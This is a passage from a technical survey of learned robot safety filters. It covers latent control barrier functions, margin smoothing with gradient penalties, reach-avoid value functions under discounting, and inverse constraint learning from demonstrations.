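The filter tests a sample of actions, 27 for a simulated car and 7,600 for a robot arm, and falls back on the safety policy if none passes. Testing 7,600 actions took about 10 milliseconds, because Q rates an action without running the world model, while predicting the next latent state for 30 actions took 115 milliseconds.

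All this requires Q to differ between actions, but a ±1 classifier makes Q nearly useless for telling them apart. The exact V equals 1 on the entire safe set, so every action that keeps the robot there scores the same, whether it leads away from danger or up to the edge. Control theorists call such a flat function saturated. It gives the filter no basis for correcting the task policy early, and the filter may need a violent correction when the value drops.

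Nakamura and colleagues demonstrate this with a car whose value function they computed on a grid, which ruled out errors from a world model or reinforcement learning. When they used a classifier as the margin, all the sampled actions in their example received similarly high scores, but roughly half of them scored as less safe with a smooth margin.

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) describes the same problem in a robot-arm planner. The planner searches for a path by following gradients, and one of its terms penalises the collision probability from a classifier. This term's gradient is almost zero far from an obstacle and spikes near one, which can trap the search. Ravula and Ramesh replaced the classifier with a barrier function with an unbounded signed output. With one fixed obstacle, the new planner succeeded in 75.6% of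 500 scenarios, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of saturation, because the barrier planner also corrects each step separately instead of adding a penalty, and its training data include pairs of successive states. With obstacles of random size and position, the barrier planner did worse than the original classifier-based planner, reaching 33.0% where the original had reached 70.5%. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop partly to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles.

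### How the slope of the margin limits the slope of the value

The Lipschitz constant of a function is its steepest slope, meaning the largest change in output per unit of distance between two inputs. Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound on this constant for the discounted safety value. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of ℓ and V. Let L_f be the corresponding constant of the dynamics, so that the same action, taken in two different states, leads to next states at most L_f times as far apart. If γL_f is below 1, then

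L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

The proof compares V at two states. If the current margin is the smaller term in the Bellman equation, V changes no faster than ℓ. Otherwise, V also depends on the next states, and its slope is at most (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V. Solving for L_V gives the fraction in the bound.

When the dynamics do not drive states apart, L_f is at most 1 and V is no steeper than the margin ℓ. With γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.1, the factor is 0.1/0.01 = 10, so V may be up to ten times as steep as ℓ. With L_f = 1.2, γL_f is 1.08, which exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no bound.

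The condition is harder to meet when γ is close to 1. Nakamura and colleagues train with γ = 0.995, which requires L_f below about 1.005. Their simulated car moves at 1 metre per second in steps of 0.1 seconds. With distance between states measured in metres and radians, its L_f is about 1.05, because two cars with slightly different headings drift apart. The theorem therefore does not cover their example in these units, although giving angles more weight in the distance would bring L_f closer to 1. They acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in a learned latent space, and that contact between objects can make the bound weak.

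The paper's upper bound shows that a gentle margin is enough for a gentle value function when the condition holds. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that smooth value functions require smooth margins, because a steep margin could still produce a flat V, for instance if every state were doomed. The case against steep margins rests on the grid example and the experiments.

A CBF filter needs a margin that changes gradually across its range instead of jumping from one end to the other at the boundary of the failure set. A small Lipschitz constant is not useful in itself, because dividing ℓ by ten makes ℓ and V ten times less steep without changing the ranking of actions.

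### Training a gentler margin from the same labels

LatentCBF obtains such a margin without any new labels. It borrows a technique from Wasserstein GANs, image generators that learn with the help of a network that tells real images from generated ones. Here, the network separates safe frames from failed ones, and no generator takes part. The loss has three terms:

L = λ_W (average ℓ on failed frames − average ℓ on safe frames) + λ_gp · average of (‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β)² + λ_sign · L_sign.

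The Wasserstein term, with weight λ_W, raises the network's output on safe frames and lowers it on failed ones. By itself it has no minimum, because the network could widen the gap between the two outputs without limit.

The gradient penalty, with weight λ_gp, stops this. It picks a random point ẑ = ηz⁻ + (1 − η)z⁺ on the straight line between the latent state z⁻ of a failed frame and the latent state z⁺ of a safe frame, with η drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It then penalizes the slope of ℓ at ẑ for differing from a target β, and the penalty is the same whether the slope is too gentle or too steep by a given amount.

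The sign loss L_sign determines where ℓ crosses zero. The previous two terms do not, because adding a constant to ℓ changes neither the difference between the averages nor the slope. L_sign is the hinge loss with δ = 0, so it is zero when an output has the correct sign and grows with the size of the output when the sign is wrong.

The paper prints the sign loss with a minimum where a hinge loss needs a maximum. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the original latent safety filter paper by Nakamura and colleagues prints the loss with the correct maximum. For a safe frame, the misprinted version is min{0, δ − ℓ(z)}. With δ = 0.5, a wrong output of −0.3 gives min{0, 0.8} = 0, while a correct output of 0.8 gives −0.3. Training with this loss would leave mistakes uncorrected and inflate outputs that were already right.

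Setting δ to zero is important for smoothness. Suppose the latent space were a line, with failed frames from 0 to 4 and safe frames from 5 to 10. A hinge loss with δ = 0.75, the value used for the comparison classifier, pushes the margin toward −0.75 at 4 and 0.75 at 5, a slope of 1.5. With δ = 0 and β = 0.1, the margin can be ℓ(z) = 0.1(z − 4.5), which rises from −0.45 at 0 to 0.55 at 10 and still classifies every frame correctly.

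The weights need tuning. Nakamura and colleagues used λ_W = 0.1, λ_gp = 10, λ_sign = 1 and β = 0.1 for the car, and λ_W = 0.2, λ_gp = 10, λ_sign = 100 and β = 0.02 for the arm. They chose β from the average slope at the start of training and kept λ_W small because too large a value could make the smoothing disappear.

A gentle margin can make the problem with discounting worse. In the line example, a frame at 3.5 is clearly a failure but has a margin of only −0.1. Suppose the margin falls from 0.5 to −0.1 in steps of 0.1 as the robot fails, then stays there because the candy has already spilled. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of zero, V is negative only for the last 19 steps before failure, compared with 68 for a ±1 classifier. With γ = 0.9, it is negative for the last 3 steps, compared with 6 for the classifier. A gentle margin therefore makes a discount factor close to 1, or a positive threshold,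 more important.

### What the gradient penalty changed

The simulated car had to drive between two round obstacles. Its task policy, trained on 200 demonstrations, some of which ended in collisions, avoided the obstacles in only 41% of runs. Nakamura and colleagues trained one margin with the gradient penalty and one without, and tested both on 100 unfiltered runs.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
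|---|---|---|
| Largest change in ℓ in one time step, averaged over runs | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| F1 score, with "safe" as the class to detect | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| False failures, as a share of all frames | 2.5% | 0.60% |
| Missed failures, as a share of all frames | 0.63% | 1.0% |

The largest jump shrank by 86%. This may be partly because the outputs were smaller overall, since a stronger penalty also lowered the average size of ℓ in the sensitivity tests. The F1 score improved because the classifier flagged fewer safe frames as failures, but it also missed more failures, which is the more dangerous error. About 14% of the frames were failures, so the share of failures it missed rose from roughly 5% to 7%.

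The next comparison paired each margin with both kinds of filter. It measured how far, on average, the filter moved the car's turn rate from the task policy's choice when the filter intervened. The turn rate could range from −2 to 2 radians per second.

| Filter | Average change, without penalty | Average change, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| CBF, α = 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
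| CBF, α = 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The paper reports that the CBF filter reduced the size of the interventions by 45% with the penalty, from a baseline of 2.0, and by 13% without it, from a baseline of 1.5. Between the two CBF filters, the penalty reduced the size from 1.3 to 1.1, or about 15%, at α = 0.95 and made no difference at α = 0.7. All the filters with the penalty kept the car safe in every run, while those without it did so in 96% or 97% of runs.

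The real arm's task policy had learned from 215 demonstrations, which included good and bad grasps, to lift an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Gradient penalty | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | Yes | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF | No | 0% | 62% | 38% |
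| CBF | Yes | 0% | 20% | 80% |

On the arm, every filter prevented all spills, so the penalty improved task completion but not safety. The success rate rose only when the CBF filter and the smooth margin were used together.

Most of the gain came from one starting position, where the unfiltered policy always spilled. There, LatentCBF completed all 20 lifts, the switching filter completed 2, and the CBF filter without the penalty completed none. From a second position, the unfiltered policy always succeeded. From the third, LatentCBF succeeded in 40% of trials, and its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

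### What the mixed training data changed

LatentCBF also changes the training data for Q. Ordinarily, the imagined runs follow the safety policy, so they contain few of the actions that a task policy would choose. A CBF filter has to evaluate those actions, so Nakamura and colleagues let the task policy control half of the imagined runs.

They tested this change separately, with the gradient penalty in both versions. Without a filter, the arm's fixed diagonal lift always spilled the candy. With mixed data, the filter removed the upward part of the motion and let the arm slide the bag along the table. Without mixed data, the arm moved erratically and spilled the candy in 20% of trials.

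The mixed data thus seem to matter for safety on the arm, while the penalty matters for finishing the task. However, the paper does not report how the version without mixed data performs when it filters the actual task policy, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 38% to 80% depends on the mixing.

The mixing also slightly changes the meaning of Q. In the runs under the task policy, the training target uses that policy's next action instead of the safest one. Q then partly estimates what happens if the robot continues its task, which can make an action look more dangerous than it would be if the safety policy took over afterwards.

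### Does a smooth margin measure distance to failure?

The gradient penalty acts on points between real latent states, which may not correspond to any scene. For example, the point halfway between the latent state of a full bag and that of a bag with candy all around it may not represent a half-finished spill. Nakamura and colleagues start their imagined runs from recorded frames to avoid this problem, but the penalty has no such safeguard.

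In the car experiment, the penalty also made the margin much smoother along the sequences of real frames, even though it did not act on them directly. But this was observed with only one encoder and one simple scene. Two successive frames of a spill could lie far apart in latent space, and the margin could still jump between them.

The slope has no physical unit either. A yes-or-no label contains no distances, so the penalty spreads the change in ℓ evenly over distance in latent space. The margin can reflect closeness to failure only to the extent that the encoder places similarly dangerous states near one another. The encoder may map a piece of candy at the lip of the bag and one deep inside to almost the same point, although the first is much closer to falling out.

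The comparison of vision features by Tabbara and colleagues is a partial test, because they smoothed their classifier during training with a gradient penalty of this kind. Correlations with true distance ranged from about 0.91 to 0.98 for the car seen from above, and from about 0.79 to 0.93 for pretrained encoders in the navigation task. In simulated traffic, several encoders reached only 0.24 to 0.60.

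Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a bare ±1 label would already have a correlation of 0.87 with distance if the distances were spread evenly and half the frames were failures. Tabbara and colleagues also do not report results for classifiers trained without the penalty, so their results do not show how much it contributed. For spilled candy, there is no agreed distance to compare the margin with.

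## What changes when the robot must also reach a goal?

An avoid-only filter allows a robot to do nothing, since a robot that leaves the bag of candy on the table will never spill it. In a reach-avoid problem, the robot must reach a goal set, such as the states in which the bag lies in a tray, without entering the failure set on the way.

Reaching a goal requires another margin function, r, which is non-negative inside the goal set and negative outside it. A classifier can learn r from labelled frames in the same way as ℓ.

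### Two margins in one recursion

For each time τ at which the robot might finish, take the smaller of r at that time and the lowest ℓ up to then. The largest of these numbers is the trajectory's score, and V is the best score that any policy can achieve:

V(s) = max over policies π and times τ ≥ 0 of min{ r(s_τ), ℓ(s_0), …, ℓ(s_τ) }.

V is non-negative exactly when some policy reaches the goal without failing first. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) has the same formula with the same signs, but adds an opponent and a time limit. The corresponding Bellman equation is

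V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }.

The inner maximum takes the better of finishing now and carrying on, and the outer minimum makes a present failure override both. V is now also negative for a robot that is stuck harmlessly in a corner and cannot reach the goal, so a negative V no longer means that failure is unavoidable.

Hsu and colleagues point out that one cannot solve for reaching the goal and for staying safe separately and then intersect the results. From some states, the robot can either reach the goal or stay safe, but not both. From others, it can reach the goal safely but is bound to fail later. These states still count as successes because the formula ignores everything after τ.

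Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward reaching the goal and penalise failure. Hsu and colleagues tried this on a point that drifts upwards past obstacles towards a target box. With a reward of 1, the method learned a decent reach-avoid set when the penalty was 1 but not when it was 0.1. When two thin obstacles blocked the way, the method failed to steer the point around them from the central region, whereas the reach-avoid version was right almost everywhere.

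### Discounting makes distant goals look unreachable

The plain recursion is not a contraction. If a bag can only stay where it is, outside the goal, and has r = −1 and ℓ = 1, every V between −1 and 1 solves the equation. Hsu and colleagues obtain a contraction with a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s), ℓ(s) } + γ min{ ℓ(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }.

Their paper uses the opposite signs, so its target margin l is −r, its safety margin g is −ℓ and its value is −V. Its Q-learning rule probably contains a misprint. The rule takes a maximum over the next action where the paper's Bellman equation takes a minimum, so a robot using the rule as printed would plan for its worst next action.

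Let r be −1 outside the goal and +1 inside, and let ℓ be +1 along the whole route. At the goal, V_0 = 1. One or more steps away, the equation becomes

V_k = −(1 − γ) + γ V_{k−1}.

Adding 1 to both sides gives V_k + 1 = γ(V_{k−1} + 1), and hence

V_k = −1 + 2γ^k.

With γ = 0.99, this is positive for up to 68 steps. From further away, the goal counts as unreachable even if the whole path to it is safe. The avoid-only problem had the opposite error, in which a doomed state more than 68 steps from failure looked safe.

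The errors have opposite signs because of the term with weight 1 − γ, which is the score the robot would get if the episode ended now. In the avoid-only problem, that score is ℓ(s), which is never lower than the true V, so it makes V too optimistic. In the reach-avoid problem, it is min{r(s), ℓ(s)}, which is never higher than the true V because the robot might score higher by continuing, so it makes V too pessimistic. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid set always lies inside the true one and, under mild conditions, approaches it as γ approaches 1.

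The proof assumes an exact solution, but neural networks make dangerous errors. Hsu and colleagues compared the sign of the learned V with what happened when they ran the learned policy. A false success is a state with a favourable V from which the policy did not safely reach the goal.

| Simulated task | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
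| Car with a low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker evading a defender | 23.3% | 6.7% |

All four tasks had exact formulas for both margins, so labelling errors did not affect the results. For the cars, Hsu and colleagues reduced the false-success rate to zero by simulating the policy from the state in question instead of relying on V. This requires an accurate simulator. A robot that works from camera images would have to use its world model and learned classifiers, and the simulated run would include their errors. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, check the learned set after training, with guarantees that hold under bounded disturbances. They tested their framework on a racing drone.

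A γ close to 1 reduces the pessimism but slows learning. Hsu and colleagues found that learning was extremely slow if they started at 0.99, so in several experiments they started at 0.8 and raised γ in stages to 0.999999. With margins of ±1 and a γ of 0.8, the method classifies a state as able to reach the goal only if the goal is at most 3 steps away.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discounts only the next value. In the example above, a state k steps from the goal then has the value γ^k. As with the similar discount for avoiding failure, the sign is correct at any distance, but far from the goal the value may be too small for a network to distinguish from 0. A harmless state from which the robot never reaches the goal has the value 0. Pan and colleagues try to compensate by dividing V by an estimate of the average discount over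 successful runs.

One benefit of discounting here is that it rewards progress. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the robot chooses its next state freely and must eventually visit state 1. Without a discount, staying in state 0 and moving to state 1 both score 1, because the robot can always move later. A policy that picks any highest-scoring action may therefore stay in state 0 for ever. With the discount of Hsu and colleagues, moving scores higher than staying. The 2026 paper instead keeps the undiscounted value and adds a timer that forces the robot to finish as early as it can while still achieving the best score.

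### When the two classifiers have different scales

The hinge loss does not fix the size of a classifier's outputs, so two separately trained classifiers may have quite different scales. This does not affect which states count as successes if transitions are predictable and there is no discount. V is non-negative if r is non-negative at some time and ℓ has been non-negative until then, and multiplying r and ℓ by different positive numbers does not change any of these signs.

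Rescaling ℓ can change which successful route the robot chooses, though. Suppose one route ends deep inside the goal set, with r = 0.8, but passes close to failure, where ℓ falls to 0.3. Another ends just inside its edge, with r = 0.4, and ℓ never falls below 0.6. The routes score 0.3 and 0.4, so the robot takes the safer one. If we multiply ℓ by ten, they score 0.8 and 0.4, and the robot takes the riskier one.

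With a discount, even the set of successful states depends on the scales. Let the goal classifier's outputs be ±R and the failure classifier's ±L. The value at the goal is then min{R, L}, and the calculation above gives

V_k = −R + (R + min{R, L}) γ^k.

This is positive when k < ln(1 + min{1, L/R}) / ln(1/γ). The table gives the greatest distance, in steps, at which a safely reachable goal can still be recognised from V.

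| L/R | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 6 | 68 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 9 | 19 |

A failure classifier with small outputs makes distant goals look unreachable, because it limits the value at the goal without reducing the penalty of −R for not having reached it.

Large failure outputs cause a different problem when a network learns V. If the failure classifier's outputs are ±20 and the goal classifier's are ±1, V ranges from −20 to 1. An error of 5% of that range is about 1, enough to change the sign of V at any successful state. Applying tanh to both outputs, as Nakamura and colleagues did for ℓ in their manipulation experiments, keeps both between −1 and 1, though they may still approach those limits at different rates.

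*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of scale by using only yes-or-no answers. The training target is 0 in a failed state, 1 in a goal state and the value of the next state otherwise. The learned value is the probability that a fixed policy reaches the goal before it fails, and the method does not search for the best policy. It needs no discount if every run is certain to end in success or failure. If a run can continue forever, the equation again has several solutions.

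Fontanari and colleagues note that a goal makes failure probabilities more informative. A robot with a 0.1% chance of failing at every step has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and is almost certain to fail in the long run. Its avoid-only probability of failure is therefore close to 1 from almost every state, whereas in a reach-avoid problem the robot is exposed to risk only until it reaches the goal.

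### A false goal and a missed failure

Labelling errors also have different effects once there is a goal. To show this, we add a tray as the goal in the five-state candy bag example. The arm can carry the bag there from the slow lift. All margins are ±1, there is no discount, and the calculation starts from V = min{r, ℓ}, or from V = ℓ in the avoid-only column.

| State | Possible next states | Correct r | Correct ℓ | Correct V | V if state 4 is labelled "goal" | V if state 5 is labelled "safe" | Avoid-only V if state 5 is labelled "safe" |
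|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bag at rest | 1 or 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Slow lift | 1, 3 or 6 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Bag yanked upwards | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4. Candy sliding out | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5. Candy on the table | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 6. Bag in the tray | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A false goal label can hide a failure that the failure classifier would detect one step later. Suppose the sliding candy looks on camera like a bag held over the tray, and the goal classifier gives state 4 a +1. The inner maximum is then max{1, −1} = 1, so the coming spill no longer counts. The outer minimum does not correct this, because no candy has reached the table yet and ℓ is correctly +1. The error spreads back to state 3, and in state 2 the tray no longer has a higher value than a yank.

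Missing the failure in state 5 does not change the reach-avoid value. The inner maximum is still −1 because no route leads from state 5 to the goal. In the avoid-only problem, the same mistake makes the entire chain look safe.

The protection disappears if the robot can still reach the goal after the failure. If the arm could still carry the half-empty bag to the tray, and the classifier also missed the candy on the table in that final picture, the values of states 3 to 5 would all rise to +1. For a failure that leaves no visible trace, such as briefly touching a hot surface, missing the moment of contact would be enough to cause the same error.

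A false goal label is therefore a safety problem. Engineers can subtract a constant from r before computing V so that only clear cases count as goals, but the robot will then fail to recognise some goals it has reached.

### Combining reach and avoid values

Another remedy is to require that the robot can remain safe after reaching the goal. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) calls this a reach always-avoid task. One can solve it in two stages, by first computing the avoid-only value V_avoid and then solving the reach-avoid problem with a stricter goal margin:

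r_new(s) = min{ r(s), V_avoid(s) }.

A state now counts as a goal only if the robot can avoid failure forever from there. In the example, V_avoid is −1 while the candy is sliding out, so the false goal label on state 4 does no harm.

The same idea works for a sequence of goals. If the robot must visit A and then B, one first computes the reach-avoid value V_B for reaching B, then uses min{r_A, V_B} as the goal margin for reaching A. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games* applies this method backwards through longer sequences, as long as the safety constraints do not become stricter after the robot reaches a goal.

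In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) extend this to tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A reach-avoid task, for example, is "stay safe until you reach the goal". They prove that the value of a complex task splits into a graph of simpler values connected by Bellman equations, such as the reach-avoid one.

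So and colleagues turn such values into safety filters. In a test with a small drone, a filter that only enforced safety kept the drone safe but let it violate the rest of its instructions, while their filter enforced the whole task. Their theory allows margins that take only two values, so a classifier's thresholded output could serve as one. However, they assume the margins are given and do not address labelling errors.

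When learned values are combined, an error in V_avoid becomes an error in the goal margin of the next stage. Discounting also makes V_avoid err towards optimism, so a goal state from which failure is inevitable but distant can still pass the stricter test. The combined value is therefore not guaranteed to be conservative, unlike the discounted reach-avoid value.

### Few camera-based systems learn both margins

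No published camera-based filter seems to learn both r and ℓ and combine them in a reach-avoid recursion. The filters of Nakamura and colleagues learn only ℓ, as does most recent work. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the avoid-only equation with a single failure classifier. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, let users state the constraint in words, but the problem is still avoid-only.

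The term "reach-avoid" can also be misleading. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses it for a monitor that checks whether a robot arm can complete its task. The margin h combines scores for how visible, recognisable and graspable the object is, and the recursion takes the minimum of h and the discounted next value. The recursion has no goal term, so an arm that hovered forever over a clearly visible, graspable object could keep a positive value. However, the labels used to train the score weights describe whole trajectories, so h may still contain some information about success.

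*V-MORALS* (2026) also works from images and divides the latent space according to where the system ends up. For a pole on a cart, it separates the states that lead to balance from those that lead to either of two kinds of fall, without margins or a reach-avoid recursion.

An older method, *LS3* (2021), comes closer to learning both sets. It trains a classifier to distinguish latent states on successful trajectories from those on unsuccessful ones. A planner then simulates many trajectories and checks whether each one avoids the obstacles in latent space and ends in a state that the classifier classifies as successful. This resembles a reach-avoid problem over a short horizon, but the robot must replan at every step because it has no reach-avoid value.

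## Can the failure set be learned from demonstrations alone?

A classifier trained on labelled frames can only learn about failures that someone has recorded. Recordings of skilled operation without failures are often easier to get, so researchers have tried to infer the failure set from those. They call this inverse constraint learning (ICL), where the "constraint" is the set of states, or of states and actions, that the demonstrator avoids.

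Safe demonstrations rarely determine the failure set. Even with ideal data, the usual methods instead recover the unsafe set, which depends on the robot the demonstrator was operating.

### Detours as evidence

A demonstrator who never enters a region may be avoiding it or may have no reason to go there, so only a detour is informative. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two bridges, with a lion on the shorter one. A learner that knows nothing about the lion can still infer from the expert taking the longer bridge that something must be wrong with the shorter one.

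To recognise a detour, the learner has to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. If the task is unknown as well, different combinations of task and constraint can explain the same behaviour, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Most methods therefore assume that the reward function is known.

A grid of nine cells shows how much ambiguity remains even then. A robot starts in A1 and must reach C1. It moves one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically, and every step costs 1. The demonstrator goes up and around in four steps, although the route through B1 takes only two.

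| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | not visited | not visited | not visited |
| Row 2 | visited | visited | visited |
| Row 1 | start | not visited | goal |

If the demonstrator always takes a shortest permitted route and only cells can be off limits, B1 must be off limits. The five cells on the demonstrated route must be safe. But A3, B3 and C3 could each be safe or off limits, so eight different constraints fit the data equally well. Even more fit if a constraint can also forbid moves, such as the step from A1 to B1.

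Real demonstrators are not perfect, so many methods assume that they choose better routes more often. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a route is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward, here minus the number of steps. The grid has 11 routes that visit no cell twice, and we can work out how likely the demonstrated one is under various constraints:

| Forbidden cells | Probability of the demonstrated route |
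|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| B3 | 10% |
| B1 | 71% |
| B1 and A3 | 88% |
| B1 and B3 | 100% |
| B1 and all of row 3 | 100% |

Forbidding B1 raises the probability of the demonstrations by far the most, but the probability keeps rising as we forbid more cells, even though we have no evidence that these are dangerous. Forbidding an unvisited cell never lowers the likelihood, so likelihood alone gives no reason to leave one open.

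### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this calculation into an algorithm. For N demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_N and a constraint C that permits all of them, the likelihood is

P(demonstrations | C) = e^{R(ξ₁)} · … · e^{R(ξ_N)} / Z(C)^N,

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over every trajectory that C permits. The numerator does not depend on C, so the best constraint is the one that makes Z(C) smallest. In other words, it rules out the trajectories that would have been most likely without it. In the grid, forbidding B1 rules out 87% of the original probability and forbidding B3 only 6%.

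To avoid forbidding everything unseen, Scobee and Sastry forbid one state, action or feature at a time, always choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability. They stop when forbidding another would barely improve the match between predicted and observed trajectories, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With our single demonstration, forbidding B1 reduces the divergence by 2.07, and then forbidding B3 reduces it by 0.34. Both reductions exceed the threshold of 0.1 they used in their experiments, so their algorithm would forbid B3 as well as B1. More demonstrations would help. If B3 is safe and B1 is not, the model predicts that 29% of demonstrators will pass through B3, and one such run is enough to show that it is safe.

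In a simulated grid of 81 cells, an algorithm given 100 demonstrations found constraints on states, actions and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so nobody would have made that move even if it were allowed. Missing the ban does no harm in the same task, but a robot that relied on the learned constraints to reach a goal on the left could break it.

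Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from earlier walks through the empty space. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three cells outside it.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) took a related approach without probabilities. They sample trajectories better than the demonstrated ones and infer that each contains at least one unsafe state. An integer program then searches for an unsafe set consistent with all the trajectories. In our grid, the only better route goes through B1.

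### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers states one by one, so it cannot handle continuous states. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden states with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 if action a is allowed in state s and near 0 if it is not. For a whole trajectory, ζ(τ) is the product of these outputs. The method alternates between two updates:

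1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost, 1 − ζ, very low. A bonus for randomness (entropy) keeps the policy close to the maximum-entropy model.
2. Run the policy, then change ζ along the gradient

   average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the policy's trajectories.

The gradient raises ζ where the demonstrators go and lowers it where the policy goes, and these terms cancel when the policy behaves like the demonstrators. An extra penalty pushes ζ towards 1 so that the constraint forbids as little as possible. Because training a policy is slow, Anwar and colleagues update ζ several times for each policy they train. They reweight the old trajectories by the ratio of the new ζ to the old one, and stop once the policies for the old and new ζ would differ too much.

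The network is much like a failure classifier, except that its labels come from who visited a state. If ζ depends only on the state, ζ − ½ has the correct sign for a margin function.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with 18 and 113 state variables that had to stay out of the region x < −3. The learned policies matched the experts. The constraint learned from the 113-variable robot, a four-legged "Ant", also allowed a point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs to reach expert performance. An ordinary classifier trained to tell expert trajectories from unconstrained ones transferred badly. It prevented all violations, but it ruled out so many other states that the robots earned less reward than with no constraint.

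### Several tasks, one constraint

Demonstrations of several tasks cover more situations than demonstrations of one, and the tasks can share constraints. For example, a robot should not break a plate whether it is clearing the table or making toast. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) treats inverse constraint learning as a game. In each round, one policy per task maximises its reward under the current constraint. The method then picks a new constraint that penalises the learned policies as much as possible relative to the experts, summed over all tasks.

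One experiment used a maze with walls that a simulated robot could pass through for a penalty. A network trained on demonstrations of only one of the ten tasks learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs did not work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

In theory, unique recovery takes far more. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many expert policies as state-action pairs, provided that no policy is a mixture of the others and the constraint limits each one. Our grid has nine cells with four moves in each, so this means 36 policies.

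Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal. They prove instead that, with enough training, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and is about as safe. A weaker guarantee holds on average for new tasks of a similar kind. These guarantees are useful for training a policy but not enough for a safety filter, which must also judge states that a good policy would never visit.

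### Barrier functions from expert data

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, do without a reward function. They need to know the robot's dynamics instead. They draw a small ball around every demonstrated state, and the union of these balls is the region they trust. Around it they place a thin layer of artificial points, which they label unsafe. Then they fit a barrier function h with three properties:

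- At demonstrated states, except those close to the layer, h is at least γ_safe.
- In the layer, h is at most −γ_unsafe.
- At each demonstrated state x, the expert's action changes h at a rate of at least −α(h(x)) + γ_dyn.

Here the γs are positive constants and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The last property above limits how quickly h may fall, as is usual for barrier functions. Robey and colleagues prove that the region where h ≥ 0 is safe if the samples are dense enough for how steep h is. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

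The learned safe set is usually much smaller than the true one. In a test with two state variables, the true limits were x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, but the experts drove in circles, so the learned safe set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.4. Robey and colleagues also taught two simulated aircraft to avoid each other, partly from human demonstrations. That test did not rely on demonstrations alone, because they drew the unsafe samples from pairs of positions close to or below the known minimum distance.

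*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to camera images in a driving simulator. The method assumes models of both the dynamics and the camera, with known error bounds, and neither model exists for spilled candy.

### Why the learned constraint is an unsafe set

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even with good data, inverse constraint learning (ICL) does not recover the failure set. It recovers the unsafe set, which is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

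The best policy is the same whether the constraint is to avoid the failure set or the unsafe set, so the two constraints cannot be told apart from safe demonstrations. A policy that never fails also never enters the unsafe set, because from there it would be bound to fail. A policy that avoids the unsafe set also avoids the failure set, which is part of it. In the five-state candy bag example, a careful demonstrator never yanks the bag, whether the failure is the candy on the table or the yank itself.

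Qadri and colleagues then prove what one round of ICL learns from perfect data:

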